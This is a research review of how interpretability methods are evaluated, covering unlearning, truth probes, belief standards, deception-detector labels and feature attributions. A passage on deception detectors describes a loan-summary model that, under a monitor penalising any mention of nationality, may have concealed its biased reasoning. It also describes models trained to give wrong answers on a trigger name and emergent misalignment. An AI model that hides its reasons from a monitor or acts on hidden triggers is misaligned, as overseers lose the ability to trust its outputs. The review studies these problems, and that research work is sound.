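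In *LACUNA* (July 2026), Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues used planted locations to test unlearning, which means making a trained model forget something. They continued training two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with the invented personal details of 1,200 people. They split the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the weights. Text about a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change all the weights. The unlearning methods then had to remove the details of people in three groups and preserve those of the other three.

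Boglioni and colleagues scored location with AUROC, the measure from the tests with planted circuits. Here it is the probability that a random weight from the groups to be forgotten shows more sign of the unlearning than a random weight from elsewhere. They measured that sign in several ways and used each method's best result. On email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO, the strongest ordinary method, was nearly as effective at forgetting as OracleGrad, which may change only the planted weights. But SimNPO's AUROC was 0.515, barely above chance. AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME, and MemFlex, which uses gradients to choose modules, scored no higher. OracleGrad scored 0.915, as expected given its restriction to the planted weights.

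Location made more difference when Boglioni and colleagues tried to recover the data. They briefly trained each unlearned model to answer questions about other people, then made 200 attempts to extract each forgotten email address. AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked many addresses, SimNPO leaked some, and OracleGrad leaked the fewest. But SimNPO and OracleGrad resisted recovery of the numerical details equally well, and MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the larger model. OracleGrad also has a different training objective from the other methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of location.

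These findings are compatible with Hase and colleagues' results, which measured only the model's output after an edit. Edits in many places can change the answer, even where the old fact is not stored, but the old fact may then remain in the model and reappear in later outputs. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) similarly distinguishes components that look a fact up from those that later extract it for the answer. Causal tracing looks for components with a strong effect on the output, and an edit to the extraction stage might fail when someone retrieves the fact by another route.

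### Localised against random interventions

The most recent evidence is more favourable to localisation. In *Where, What, and How to Forget* (November 2026), Das and Roy studied how to remove hazardous knowledge from three open models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters. Their method, LOCUS, pairs each hazardous question with a harmless one on the same topic and patches activations from each run into the other. A module scores highly if patching in its harmless activations weakens the model's preference for the correct hazardous answer, and if patching its hazardous activations into the harmless run strengthens that preference.

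Das and Roy then applied the same intervention to the highest-scoring modules and to random sets of the same size. When the sets were small, intervening on the highest-scoring modules generally reduced accuracy on the hazardous questions much more. The gap narrowed as the sets grew, because a large random set is likely to include some of the important modules. A comparison that changes much of the model could therefore miss a real benefit from localisation.

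Their figures for Qwen3-8B show the benefit of keeping changes small. Editing 1% of the parameters lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions from 62.1% to 41.2%, while the model kept 96.1% of its performance on other tests. Editing 5% lowered accuracy only a little further, to 38.8%, but reduced retained performance to 91.8%.

Das and Roy's result doesn't contradict Wang and Veitch, who also found that their selected heads beat random ones until they trained the best edit for each location. Das and Roy used one kind of intervention throughout, so their comparison shows that location helps that intervention but doesn't rule out other locations. They also chose modules by causal effect and removed a broad capability, whereas Wang and Veitch chose heads by probe accuracy and inserted a new answer. Das and Roy's result is more relevant to someone who has a fixed method and wants to change as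 little of a model as possible.

Even so, further training on the hazardous material restored much of the knowledge their edits had removed, although more slowly than after the other unlearning methods they tested.

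## Does an accurate probe read the world, the model's belief or the model's answer?

Das and Roy used a model's answers to judge whether it still had hazardous knowledge. A probe is a more direct check because it takes the model's activations as input, rather than its answers. But researchers usually grade truth probes against facts about the world, so a high score doesn't show what in the model the probe detects.

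### Training and scoring a probe

To make a linear probe for truth, researchers take four steps:

1. They collect statements that they know to be true or false, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly".
2. They run the model on each statement and store its activations *h* at one layer, usually at the last token.
3. They fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the value *p* below is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones.
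4. They test the result on new statements.

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

This is logistic regression, which *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) uses with a penalty on large weights to limit overfitting. The even simpler mass-mean probe sets *w* to the average activation on true statements minus the average on false ones.

A probe's accuracy is the share of new statements that fall on the right side of a threshold, normally *p* = 0.5. Its AUROC is the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. Suppose two true statements score 0.9 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in three of the four true-false pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. Accuracy is only 50%, because 0.4 and 0.6 both fall on the wrong side of 0.5. A threshold of 0.3 would raise accuracy to 75% without changing AUROC.

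A probe is trained to match its labels, so its score measures world correctness if the labels record whether each statement is true, and output match if they record what the model answers. Nobody has labels for what the model believes, so researchers must infer belief from a probe trained on something else.

### Cases that separate the three readings

On most test statements, the facts, the model's likely belief and its answer all coincide, so a probe could be reading any of them. With only two truth values, at most one of the three can differ from the other two, which leaves three kinds of informative case:

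| Case | In the world | Model's likely belief | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model repeats a misconception from its training data | false | true | true |
| The model plays Aristotle and says the Sun orbits the Earth | false | false | true |
| A model trained on a planted falsehood plays a sceptic who denies it | false | true | false |

A probe that marks the misconception as false is tracking the world, or at least something closer to the world than to this model, while one that marks the Aristotle sentence as true is tracking the model's answer. Only the planted falsehood isolates the model's belief, and using it requires confidence that the planting worked. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026), the source of the Aristotle example, cites earlier evidence that fine-tuning can plant claims that behave much like genuine knowledge,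 although claims that contradict basic facts remain fragile.

Every entry in the belief column is a guess, because a model that repeats a misconception may believe it or may be imitating people who do.

### A probe that beats the model's answers

In a talk titled *Cognitive Dissonance*, Stephen Casper described a common pattern in which a model answers about 70% of questions correctly while a probe on its activations gets about 75%. The gap might mean that on 5% of the questions the model internally represents the correct answer but gives a false one. Casper treated the stronger claim, that the model intends to deceive, as a hypothesis to test.

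The totals alone don't support either conclusion. If the model gets 30 of 100 questions wrong, a probe with 75% accuracy might correct five of those mistakes and make no new ones, for an output match of 95%. It might instead correct all 30 and get 25 other questions wrong, for an output match of 45%. Either way, each point of accuracy the probe gains over the model lowers its output match by at least one point, so someone trying to predict what the model will say should count the corrections as errors.

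The best-known attempt to get past a model's answers without an answer key is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. It works as follows:

1. Turn each question into two statements, one that answers it "Yes" and one that answers it "No".
2. Store the activations for both, and subtract each group's average so that the probe can't simply detect the word "Yes".
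3. Train a probe that gives the two statements probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, by minimising the average of

[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should if exactly one statement is true. The second term penalises probabilities near 0.5, because otherwise a probe could get a loss of zero by outputting 0.5 every time.

Neither term in the CCS loss depends on the model's answer, so a CCS probe can contradict the model, and researchers then score it on whether it is correct about the world. The loss doesn't depend on the truth either, so a probe that gives 1 to every "Yes" statement and 0 to every "No" statement has a loss of zero but contains no information about any question. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found that such probes reached losses of around 0.0001,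 compared with around 0.01 for probes that tracked the truth, so choosing the probe with the lowest loss meant choosing a useless one. Even with safeguards against this, CCS probes on base models, which have had no training as assistants, had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.58.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that after step 2 removes the difference between "Yes" and "No", CCS tends to find the next most prominent feature of the text, which may not be knowledge.

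### Did the probe find the property or learn it?

A flexible enough probe can memorise the right labels even if the activations contain nothing relevant. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, train a second probe of the same design on random labels:

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

One of Hewitt and Liang's tasks is to identify parts of speech. The control assigns each distinct word a random part of speech and keeps it fixed, so a probe can do well only by memorising words. Suppose a linear probe gets 97% on the real task and 70% on the control, while a small neural network gets 97% and 92%. The linear probe's selectivity, the gap between its two scores, is 27 points and the network's is 5, so the linear probe's success is better evidence about the activations. On this task, Hewitt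 and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than neural networks of similar accuracy.

The random-label control has its own problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but always has the same label in the control, which makes the control an unnatural task that suits a pure memoriser. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting a language model. It got 74.5% on random labels, for a selectivity of 19.8 points. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but other tests in the paper pointed the opposite way. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that success on random labels comes entirely from the probe.

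Researchers can also design the random labels to test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the chain, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. One control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels beat this control by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in another.

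Plain random labels are much less informative for truth probes than for word-level probes. A word-level probe can memorise random labels because the same words recur at test time, but statements usually appear only once, so a truth probe trained on random labels will score about 50% on new statements however flexible it is. Any truth probe that beats chance then looks selective, including one that detects how familiar a statement sounds. Even a highly selective truth probe may therefore have found a different property that usually accompanies truth. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, takes high selectivity to mean that the activations encode the target property, which is too strong a conclusion for truth.

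Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, tests whether the model uses what a probe can read:

1. Train a linear probe and scale its weights to a direction *w* of length 1.
2. Remove that direction from the activations: *h*′ = *h* − (*w*·*h*)*w*.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no linear probe beats chance.
4. Let the model continue from the altered activations and measure how much its performance drops.

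effect = performance before removal − performance after removal

Removing the same number of random directions provides a baseline. If removing the property has no more effect than that, the probe could probably read the property but the model didn't use it, although backup components could also be hiding a real dependence. The test measures causal effect, and it can't distinguish truth from a property closely correlated with truth, since removing one may well remove the other.

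### Which output should a probe beat?

Claims that a model contains knowledge missing from its answers depend on how researchers obtain those answers. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used fifty multiple-choice questions with known answers. For each question, they subtracted the average activation for the wrong answers from the activation for the right one, then averaged these differences into a single direction. On a new question, the method picks the option whose activation lies furthest along that direction.

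On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, accuracy rose from 48% to 80% for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and from 46% to 59% for a Llama model with 8 billion. The baseline was cloze scoring, which compares the probability the model assigns to each option's text after the question. This is a weak way to get an answer, because the result depends on how each option is worded and the prompt doesn't list the options together. The same model might score higher if the prompt listed all the options and asked it to choose one, so a gain over cloze scoring doesn't show that the model encodes knowledge it can't express in its answers.

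The gain disappeared when the model wrote its own answers. In one test, a model produced five answers to each trivia question, and the answer picked using the direction was right 35.3% of the time. The model's default answer was right 36.0% of the time, and a perfect choice among the five would have reached 46.7%. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to the generated answers being longer and more loosely worded than the short answers used to find the direction.

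The largest gains came on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The direction beat cloze scoring there by 38 to 52 points in all five models. This could be the misconception case from the table, where the model represents the truth internally but answers with a popular falsehood. *Correctness Is a Direction* suggests that generation does fail to pass on an internal signal. But the direction was also learned from fifty labelled TruthfulQA examples. In three small models, a direction learned from the science questions beat cloze scoring on TruthfulQA by only 5 to 13 points, compared with 38 to 45 for TruthfulQA's own direction. Much of the gain may therefore come from learning what right answers on this benchmark tend to look like.

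Gorbett and colleagues compared each probe's AUROC with that of the model's own yes/no confidence on the half of the statements about which the model was most confident, where an error is most worrying. On TruthfulQA, where the fifteen models gave the wrong answer to 39% of these statements, the probes' median advantage was 0.18 for mass-mean probes and 0.30 for logistic ones, and it was positive for every model. On three other datasets, which contain film reviews, reading passages and inference problems, the medians ranged from 0.01 to 0.12.

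Some of the probes' largest advantages reflect the model's failure to answer well. On simple factual statements, the logistic probe for GPT-J, an older model, had an advantage of 0.54. Since no probe can exceed an AUROC of 1, the model's own confidence must have scored 0.46 or less, which is no better than guessing. The advantage never exceeded 0.06 for the largest model, a Llama with 405 billion parameters. Size doesn't fully explain the differences, because probes for two newer models with around 30 billion parameters had advantages of 0.3 or more on several datasets. Gorbett and colleagues ran all the models without a chat format or step-by-step reasoning, which may have weakened some of the answers.

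They acknowledge that the probes had labelled examples and the outputs did not. They reply that the output is a single number, so calibrating it would only move the threshold. This answers the objection about calibration, but a better prompt could change how the model ranks the statements.

When Gorbett and colleagues set the probes and outputs to accept the same number of statements, pairs of models jointly accepted 13.3% of false claims when judged by their outputs and 9.1% when judged by mass-mean probes. Nearly all of the improvement came from the probes' higher accuracy. The probes' errors were at least as correlated between models as the outputs' errors, so reading activations did not make one model a more independent check on another.

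Other baselines can also account for a probe's success. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) predicted whether a model's answer would be correct, first from features of the question, such as its category and wording, and then from the activations. The activations were more accurate by only 2.4 points overall, which was within the noise, but by 7.4 points at predicting whether the model would refuse to answer or make something up. The paper's explanation is that the model itself determines whether it refuses, so its activations must encode that outcome, whereas correctness depends on the world and the model need not represent it.

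*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that a probe can appear accurate early in a model's reasoning because it recognises hard questions. When the baseline included question difficulty, the activations added little to comparisons between answers to different questions, but they still helped to separate right from wrong answers to the same question. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) warns that researchers can increase a probe's apparent contribution by weakening the baseline, even while the combined detector gets worse. It recommends reporting the baseline, the activations alone, the two combined and the gain. Some of its own gains from activations remained, including about 0.04 for one Llama model on multiple-choice questions when the baseline included the full text of the response.

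### When does a readout count as a belief?

A probe can beat every output baseline and still have found something other than a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right on subjects where the model should know the answer.
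- **Coherence:** it respects logic, so that a statement and its negation get opposite verdicts, paraphrases get the same verdict, and it also works for combinations such as "A and B".
- **Uniformity:** the same way of decoding it works across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it, in the way one would expect of a belief, to determine what to output.

Herrmann and Levinstein defend accuracy as a requirement for belief, even though beliefs can be false. They argue that true beliefs would help explain why models perform well, and that interpreting a stranger's language also starts with obvious facts on which the stranger is probably right. They regard this as a starting point and leave false beliefs until there is a reliable method. The drawback is that accuracy tests use settled facts that the model should know, and on those facts belief and truth coincide. Properties like "true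 and easy to verify online" or "believed by most Westerners" coincide with them too.

Herrmann and Levinstein had already found a probe that met the standard of accuracy but not that of coherence. It was more than 80% accurate on common facts, but accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when they added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", even after some training on other negated sentences. The drop may not be due to a defect in the model, because Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained new probes on the negated sentences themselves and found no loss of performance, at least when the probes were small neural networks.

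Haller and colleagues did find losses with other changes. On simple true/false statements, probes on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters began with an AUROC of at least 0.96. It fell when the researchers added typos, rearranged the sentences to sound like Yoda, or translated them into French or Spanish. Because they retrained the probes on the altered text, they attribute the decline to the model's representations. The decline was about as steep on questions the model had answered correctly in their original form. On the simple statements, performance declined faster when the researchers asked the model whether each statement was true than when they used probes.

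Typos are a rather harsh test of belief, since a person might also fail to understand a garbled sentence. Translation is a fairer test, and it hurt the probes' performance more than typos did, even though the translated text was no less predictable to the model than the original. A French translation expresses the same fact as the original sentence, so a readout that depends on the language is a poor candidate for a belief about that fact.

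Coherence can be tested without an answer key, but a probe can easily be coherent and still be wrong. Gorbett and colleagues trained probes on both statements in pairs such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". The probes could still accept the false statement and reject the true one, which is coherent. On three datasets, such reversals made up 23% to 73% of the cases in which two models' probes accepted the same false claim.

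Armstrong and colleagues found little uniformity. In most of their five models, the directions for science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA were nearly perpendicular. When they used the science direction to choose sensible endings for everyday scenes, accuracy was 11 to 27 points lower than with cloze scoring. They interpret this as several independent kinds of correctness inside the model, but it could equally mean that each direction picks up features of one benchmark. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that better decoding methods might reveal a uniformity that a single direction misses.

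The standard of use requires an intervention. If researchers push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, a model that relied on it should give worse advice about what to carry in the rain. Probe accuracy can't substitute for this test. Wang and Veitch found that the attention heads with the most accurate truth probes were often no better places to steer the model than random heads. Use is also harder to test for beliefs than for grammar. Changing a subject from plural to singular should change "are" to "is", but the effect of changing a belief depends on what the model is trying to do, because it needs true beliefs both to lie and to be honest.

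### Role-play and the model's answer

When a model plays a character, its answers can differ from both its beliefs and the facts. Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B to play fifteen historical characters, such as Darwin, and measured how a truth probe scored falsehoods that the character would have believed. The model took on the characters' identities in 98% of checks, but the scores of these falsehoods rose by only 0.05 on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. So the probe was evidently not just reading the model's answers. When the model had asserted one of the falsehoods and the researchers asked whether it was sure, it defended the claim 14% of the time.

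Other kinds of training changed the probe's scores more. Emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general, raised the scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28. The model defended false claims from a wider range of topics 56% of the time. A more thorough form of character training raised the scores of the characters' beliefs by only 0.12, but the model defended those beliefs 62% of the time. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different statements, but the two training methods rank in opposite orders on the probe and the behavioural test, so at least one of these measures of belief is imperfect.

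The characters' outdated beliefs scored 0.43 after the role-play training, which implies that they scored about 0.38 before it, well above the average falsehood. Claims like "the luminiferous aether transmits light waves" were once respectable, so the probe may respond partly to how plausible a statement sounds or how often people have asserted it. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track coherence or likelihood, and they use "belief" only as shorthand for what the probes and behavioural tests measure.

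### Labels for deception

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. Labelling a model's behaviour as deceptive therefore requires knowing what the model believes and intends, which we can't look up in an encyclopedia as we could whether penguins fly. Tests of mechanism match have the same problem, because the correct answer depends on what is inside the network that the tool is supposed to explain.

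Smith and colleagues start by noting that strategy is hard to tell from reflex. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet and then go out to play. It might be misleading its owner, or it might have learned that whining gets the door opened. One test is whether the dog gives up when the owner is clearly sceptical. Researchers can similarly vary what a model's prompt implies about the other party and check whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly.

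In one of their examples, a model summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and the model came to describe applicants from other countries more critically. It might have been concealing its reasons, or it might have learned a habit of writing harshly about some countries. The summaries would look the same either way, but a label of strategic deception would be correct only if the model was concealing its reasons.

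Assistants usually avoid deception, so researchers often obtain examples by placing the model in a fictional scenario that calls for it. The model may be deceiving, or just playing a deceptive character as instructed. Some researchers avoid the question of intent by detecting statements that the model represents as false. But a model playing Aristotle makes such statements without misleading anyone, and a detector trained on them might learn to recognise role-play instead of deception.

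Even the labels for belief can be wrong, because a prompt sometimes seems to change what the model believes. If a model gives one answer in an ordinary conversation and the opposite answer when the prompt includes a document supporting it, both answers may be honest. A dataset that labels the second answer as a lie would score a probe as wrong for classifying it as honest.

Researchers can train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. They then know which answers are wrong and why the model gives them, but not whether the model is trying to make Alice believe anything. A trained reflex seems more likely.

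Smith and colleagues think that such workarounds are useful but insufficient. They also mention the hope that a detector trained on simple deception will generalise to strategic deception, as has often happened elsewhere in machine learning. Checking that would still require examples of strategic deception that researchers could label with confidence. Without them in the test set, a detector that caught all the simple deception but missed the strategic kind would score the same as one that caught both.

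## Should an attribution fit the model or fit the facts?

An attribution is a more modest claim than a deception detector's result, since it only divides credit for an output among parts of the input. But suppose two of those parts always occur together and the model uses only one. Both are equally informative about the right answer, so crediting the unused part would be wrong about the model, even though it would be a reasonable description of the data.

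### Credit when features are missing

Many attributions to input features use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings. The players join one at a time, in random order, and a player's Shapley value is the average amount by which the earnings rise when that player joins. In a model the players are the input features, and the earnings *v*(*S*) are the model's expected output when only the features in the set *S* are known. With *M* features, the credit for feature *i* is

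φᵢ = (1/*M*!) Σ [*v*(*S* with *i* added) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum runs over all *M*! possible orders, and *S* is the set of features that come before *i* in each.

Models need a value for every feature, so absent features must be filled in. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways to do this. Interventional Shapley values draw the absent features from the whole dataset, regardless of the known features, while observational Shapley values draw them only from cases that match the known features.

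Suppose *x*₁ and *x*₂ are each 0 or 1 with equal chance, *x*₂ always equals *x*₁, and the model outputs *x*₁. We want to explain the output of 1 on the input (1, 1). These are the expected outputs:

| Known features | Interventional | Observational |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *x*₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *x*₂ = 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Under the interventional method, knowing *x*₂ reveals nothing about *x*₁, so adding *x*₂ never changes the expected output. Adding *x*₁ always raises it from 0.5 to 1, so *x*₁ gets a credit of 0.5 and *x*₂ gets 0. Under the observational method, *x*₂ = 1 implies *x*₁ = 1. Whichever feature is added first raises the expected output by 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each gets a credit of 0.25, averaged over the two orders.

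The interventional credits match the model's mechanism, but they depend on inputs that never occur. If a model gives the same outputs as this one on (0, 0) and (1, 1) but outputs *a* on (1, 0) and *b* on (0, 1), its interventional credit for *x*₁ is (1 + *a* − *b*)/4. The original model has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, so its credit is 0.5. A model that outputs *x*₂ instead has *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, so its credit is 0, although the two models give the same output on all real data. The observational credits are 0.25 for each feature in both models, so they can't be used to tell which feature a model uses.

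### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on the purpose. One of their examples is a bank whose rejected applicants want to know what they could change. The bank's model makes the decision, so the explanation should be true to the model. Using data from a lending website, they trained a logistic regression to predict default and ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value. They then replaced as many as ten features, in that order, with their average values. The predicted log odds of default fell much further when the ranking used interventional Shapley values.

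That result follows from the arithmetic. In a linear model with coefficient βᵢ and average feature value μᵢ, the interventional credit is βᵢ(*x*ᵢ − μᵢ), which is exactly how much the prediction changes when someone resets that feature to its average, so no ranking could do better on this test. But the test assumes that an applicant can change one feature without affecting the others, which isn't always realistic.

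Chen and colleagues' other main example is a biologist who wants to know which genes determine the response to a cancer drug and has no particular interest in the model. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Observational values recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional values because they could assign credit to genes the model had dropped. Switching to an Elastic Net, which tends to keep correlated features together, also helped because it spread the credit even with interventional values.

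An attribution can be true to the data without being correct about causes. Chen and colleagues also trained a model to predict mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index received observational credit, although the model never used it, because it correlates with features the model did use. In the X-ray networks that relied on posture, observational credit would similarly spread to anything that accompanied posture in the images, even if it had nothing to do with COVID-19.

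Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, make a stronger case for observational values. They object that interventional values require running the model on unrealistic combinations of features, where its outputs may be arbitrary, and that this can hide the model's reliance on a sensitive attribute. They trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earned over $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the data, but the overall interventional credit for sex dropped to zero. The observational credits for the two networks were similar.

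An attribution of zero for sex may correctly describe which inputs the new network reads, if it now gets the same information from features that correlate with sex. An auditor concerned about unequal treatment would still want to know that the predictions had hardly changed. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes a more worrying result from earlier work. Researchers took models that relied only on a sensitive feature, such as racial background, and changed their behaviour only on unrealistic inputs. The interventional values then gave the feature no credit, which was wrong about how the models worked on real data.

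Frye and colleagues also tested both methods on artificial outliers. Each ordinary data point consisted of 20 noisy readings of one hidden value, while in an outlier the first five readings contradicted the others. A detector classified every point correctly. Interventional credit failed to rank those five features highest in a quarter of cases at the lowest noise level and in two-thirds at the highest, while observational credit made far fewer errors. However, the researchers chose the correct answer based on how they generated the data, and the detector may have used different clues. The experiment is therefore a better test of whether an attribution fits the data than of whether it fits the model.

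*shapr* (2025), which presents a package for observational values, acknowledges that interventional values remain common partly because they are simpler to compute and have good software. People may also prefer them. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports that analysts gave the highest clarity rating to a variant that treats all absent features as independent, although it produces even more unrealistic inputs.

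### Deleting features, with and without retraining

The deletion test from Shanklin and colleagues' comparison also works on images and tables, where a neutral value, such as an image's average colour, replaces the highest-ranked features. Because the model stays the same, this is a test of causal effect. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists another test of faithfulness, which checks whether the credits add up to the difference between the model's output on the input being explained and its output on a baseline input. Shapley values pass this test automatically.

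As with circuit ablation, performance may drop because the replacement is unusual rather than because information was lost, and the choice of replacement matters. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites a study in which changing the neutral replacement value altered the ranking of six attribution methods.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to solve this with RemOve And Retrain (ROAR):

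1. Compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels in all of them with the average colour.
3. Train new models from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. A larger drop gives the attribution a better score.

When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, the original model's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but models retrained on the altered images reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held enough information to classify most of the images, and most of the original drop occurred because the altered images were unfamiliar to the model.

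But retraining also changes what the test measures. In the example with *x*₁ and *x*₂, suppose the correct answer is *x*₁ and the neutral value is 0. The accuracies are then:

| Feature removed | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 50% | 100% |
| *x*₂ | 100% | 100% |
| Both | 50% | 50% |

The original model fails without *x*₁, so the deletion test identifies the feature it uses. A retrained model can switch to *x*₂, so ROAR gives an attribution the same score whether it names the right feature or the wrong one. *GANMEX* (2020) draws the same distinction between deletion, which measures a particular model, and ROAR, which is more an indication of which features matter in the dataset. Frye and colleagues found a similar link between retraining and observational Shapley values. They trained 1,024 models to predict LSD use, one for each possible subset of ten features, and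 calculated how much accuracy each feature added. The results agreed with the observational values for a single model trained on all ten.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is a different model and that, when features are redundant, accuracy can hold steady until all of them are removed. They recommend testing several levels of removal and comparing each drop in accuracy with the drop under a random ranking. They argue that if accuracy does fall, the removed features were very likely informative to the original model.

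Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, show why even a large drop in accuracy can be misleading. In their counterexample, the label equals the first of two independent coin flips, and an attribution names whichever flip the model supposedly relies on. An attribution that instead always names the first flip contains no information about the model, yet it gets the best possible ROAR score because ROAR then always removes the flip that determines the label.

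Real images show a related problem. On a dataset of bird photographs, Song and colleagues erased half of each image, either as scattered random pixels or as a single random block. Retrained accuracy was 71% with scattered pixels and 28% with the block, although neither choice used the model. Blurring an attribution makes its highest-ranked pixels clump together, and this improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, though some of the improvements were small. Blurring may suppress noise and make a map easier to use, but it can't add information about the model, so a better ROAR score isn't enough to show that one attribution reveals more about a model than another.

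This bias may affect Hooker and colleagues' findings. Simple gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking under ROAR, while two methods that combine estimates from noisy copies of an image did much better. Their smoother maps could account for part of that advantage. Retraining can also err in the other direction. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that a new model may learn from the positions of the missing pixels.

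### What an attribution can reveal about a model

At a minimum, an attribution should change when the model does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and by training networks on randomly shuffled labels. In both tests, they compared the new saliency maps with the originals.

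Gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel, and GradCAM, which uses gradients in a late layer, both passed the weight-randomisation test. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during backpropagation, produced nearly the same maps even with random weights. Its maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no model or training data. Integrated gradients, here computed between a blank image and the real one, still produced a recognisable bird after the weights in several blocks of layers had been randomised, although the signs of the attributions changed almost immediately. Someone judging the map by eye could therefore miss that the model had stopped working.

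Failing these checks is evidence against a method, but the result depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Both ordinary and guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, and their maps differed from those for a random network. One explanation is that when a picture shows a single bird, the bird's edges are a reasonable attribution for almost any model. Passing is weak evidence for a method, because a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

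Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some attributions can't answer common questions about a model. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the credits add up to the model's output minus its average output on some set of baseline inputs.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the credit it would get from its own function alone.

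Interventional Shapley values and integrated gradients are both complete and linear. For a model with one feature *t*, a baseline of *t* = 0 and an input of *t* = 1, completeness fixes the credit at *f*(1) − *f*(0). If *f*(*t*) = *t*, the credit is 1 and the output is rising at *t* = 1. If *f*(*t*) = 3*t* − 2*t*², the credit is also 1, but the output is falling at *t* = 1. A loan applicant who learns that income contributed +1 therefore can't tell whether earning slightly more would help.

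The theorem extends this to any number of features. Suppose a user sees only the attribution and has to decide whether the output rises or falls with a feature. The user's worst-case chance of recognising a rising model and worst-case chance of recognising a falling one add up to at most 1, which tossing a coin also achieves. The proof assumes that the possible models include sufficiently varied piecewise linear functions, as neural networks do, and that the baseline extends beyond the neighbourhood the user is asking about. It doesn't apply if the user knows that the model is linear, which is why interventional values worked so well in the loan experiment.

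A worst-case theorem may not describe ordinary networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight standard datasets. Shapley values and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at predicting whether raising a feature would increase the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did better on tables of data, but no method beat guessing on images. The researchers found the correct answers by changing each feature in small steps and rerunning the model, and they recommend that users do the same. This method answers a question about the model directly, provided the question is precise.

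*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) adds a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful to each model, stable across equally good models and complete. In the earlier example, a faithful ranking puts *x*₁ first for the model that outputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ first for the model that outputs *x*₂. A stable ranking has to be the same for both models, so a ranking that is both faithful and stable must leave the two features unranked, which makes it incomplete.

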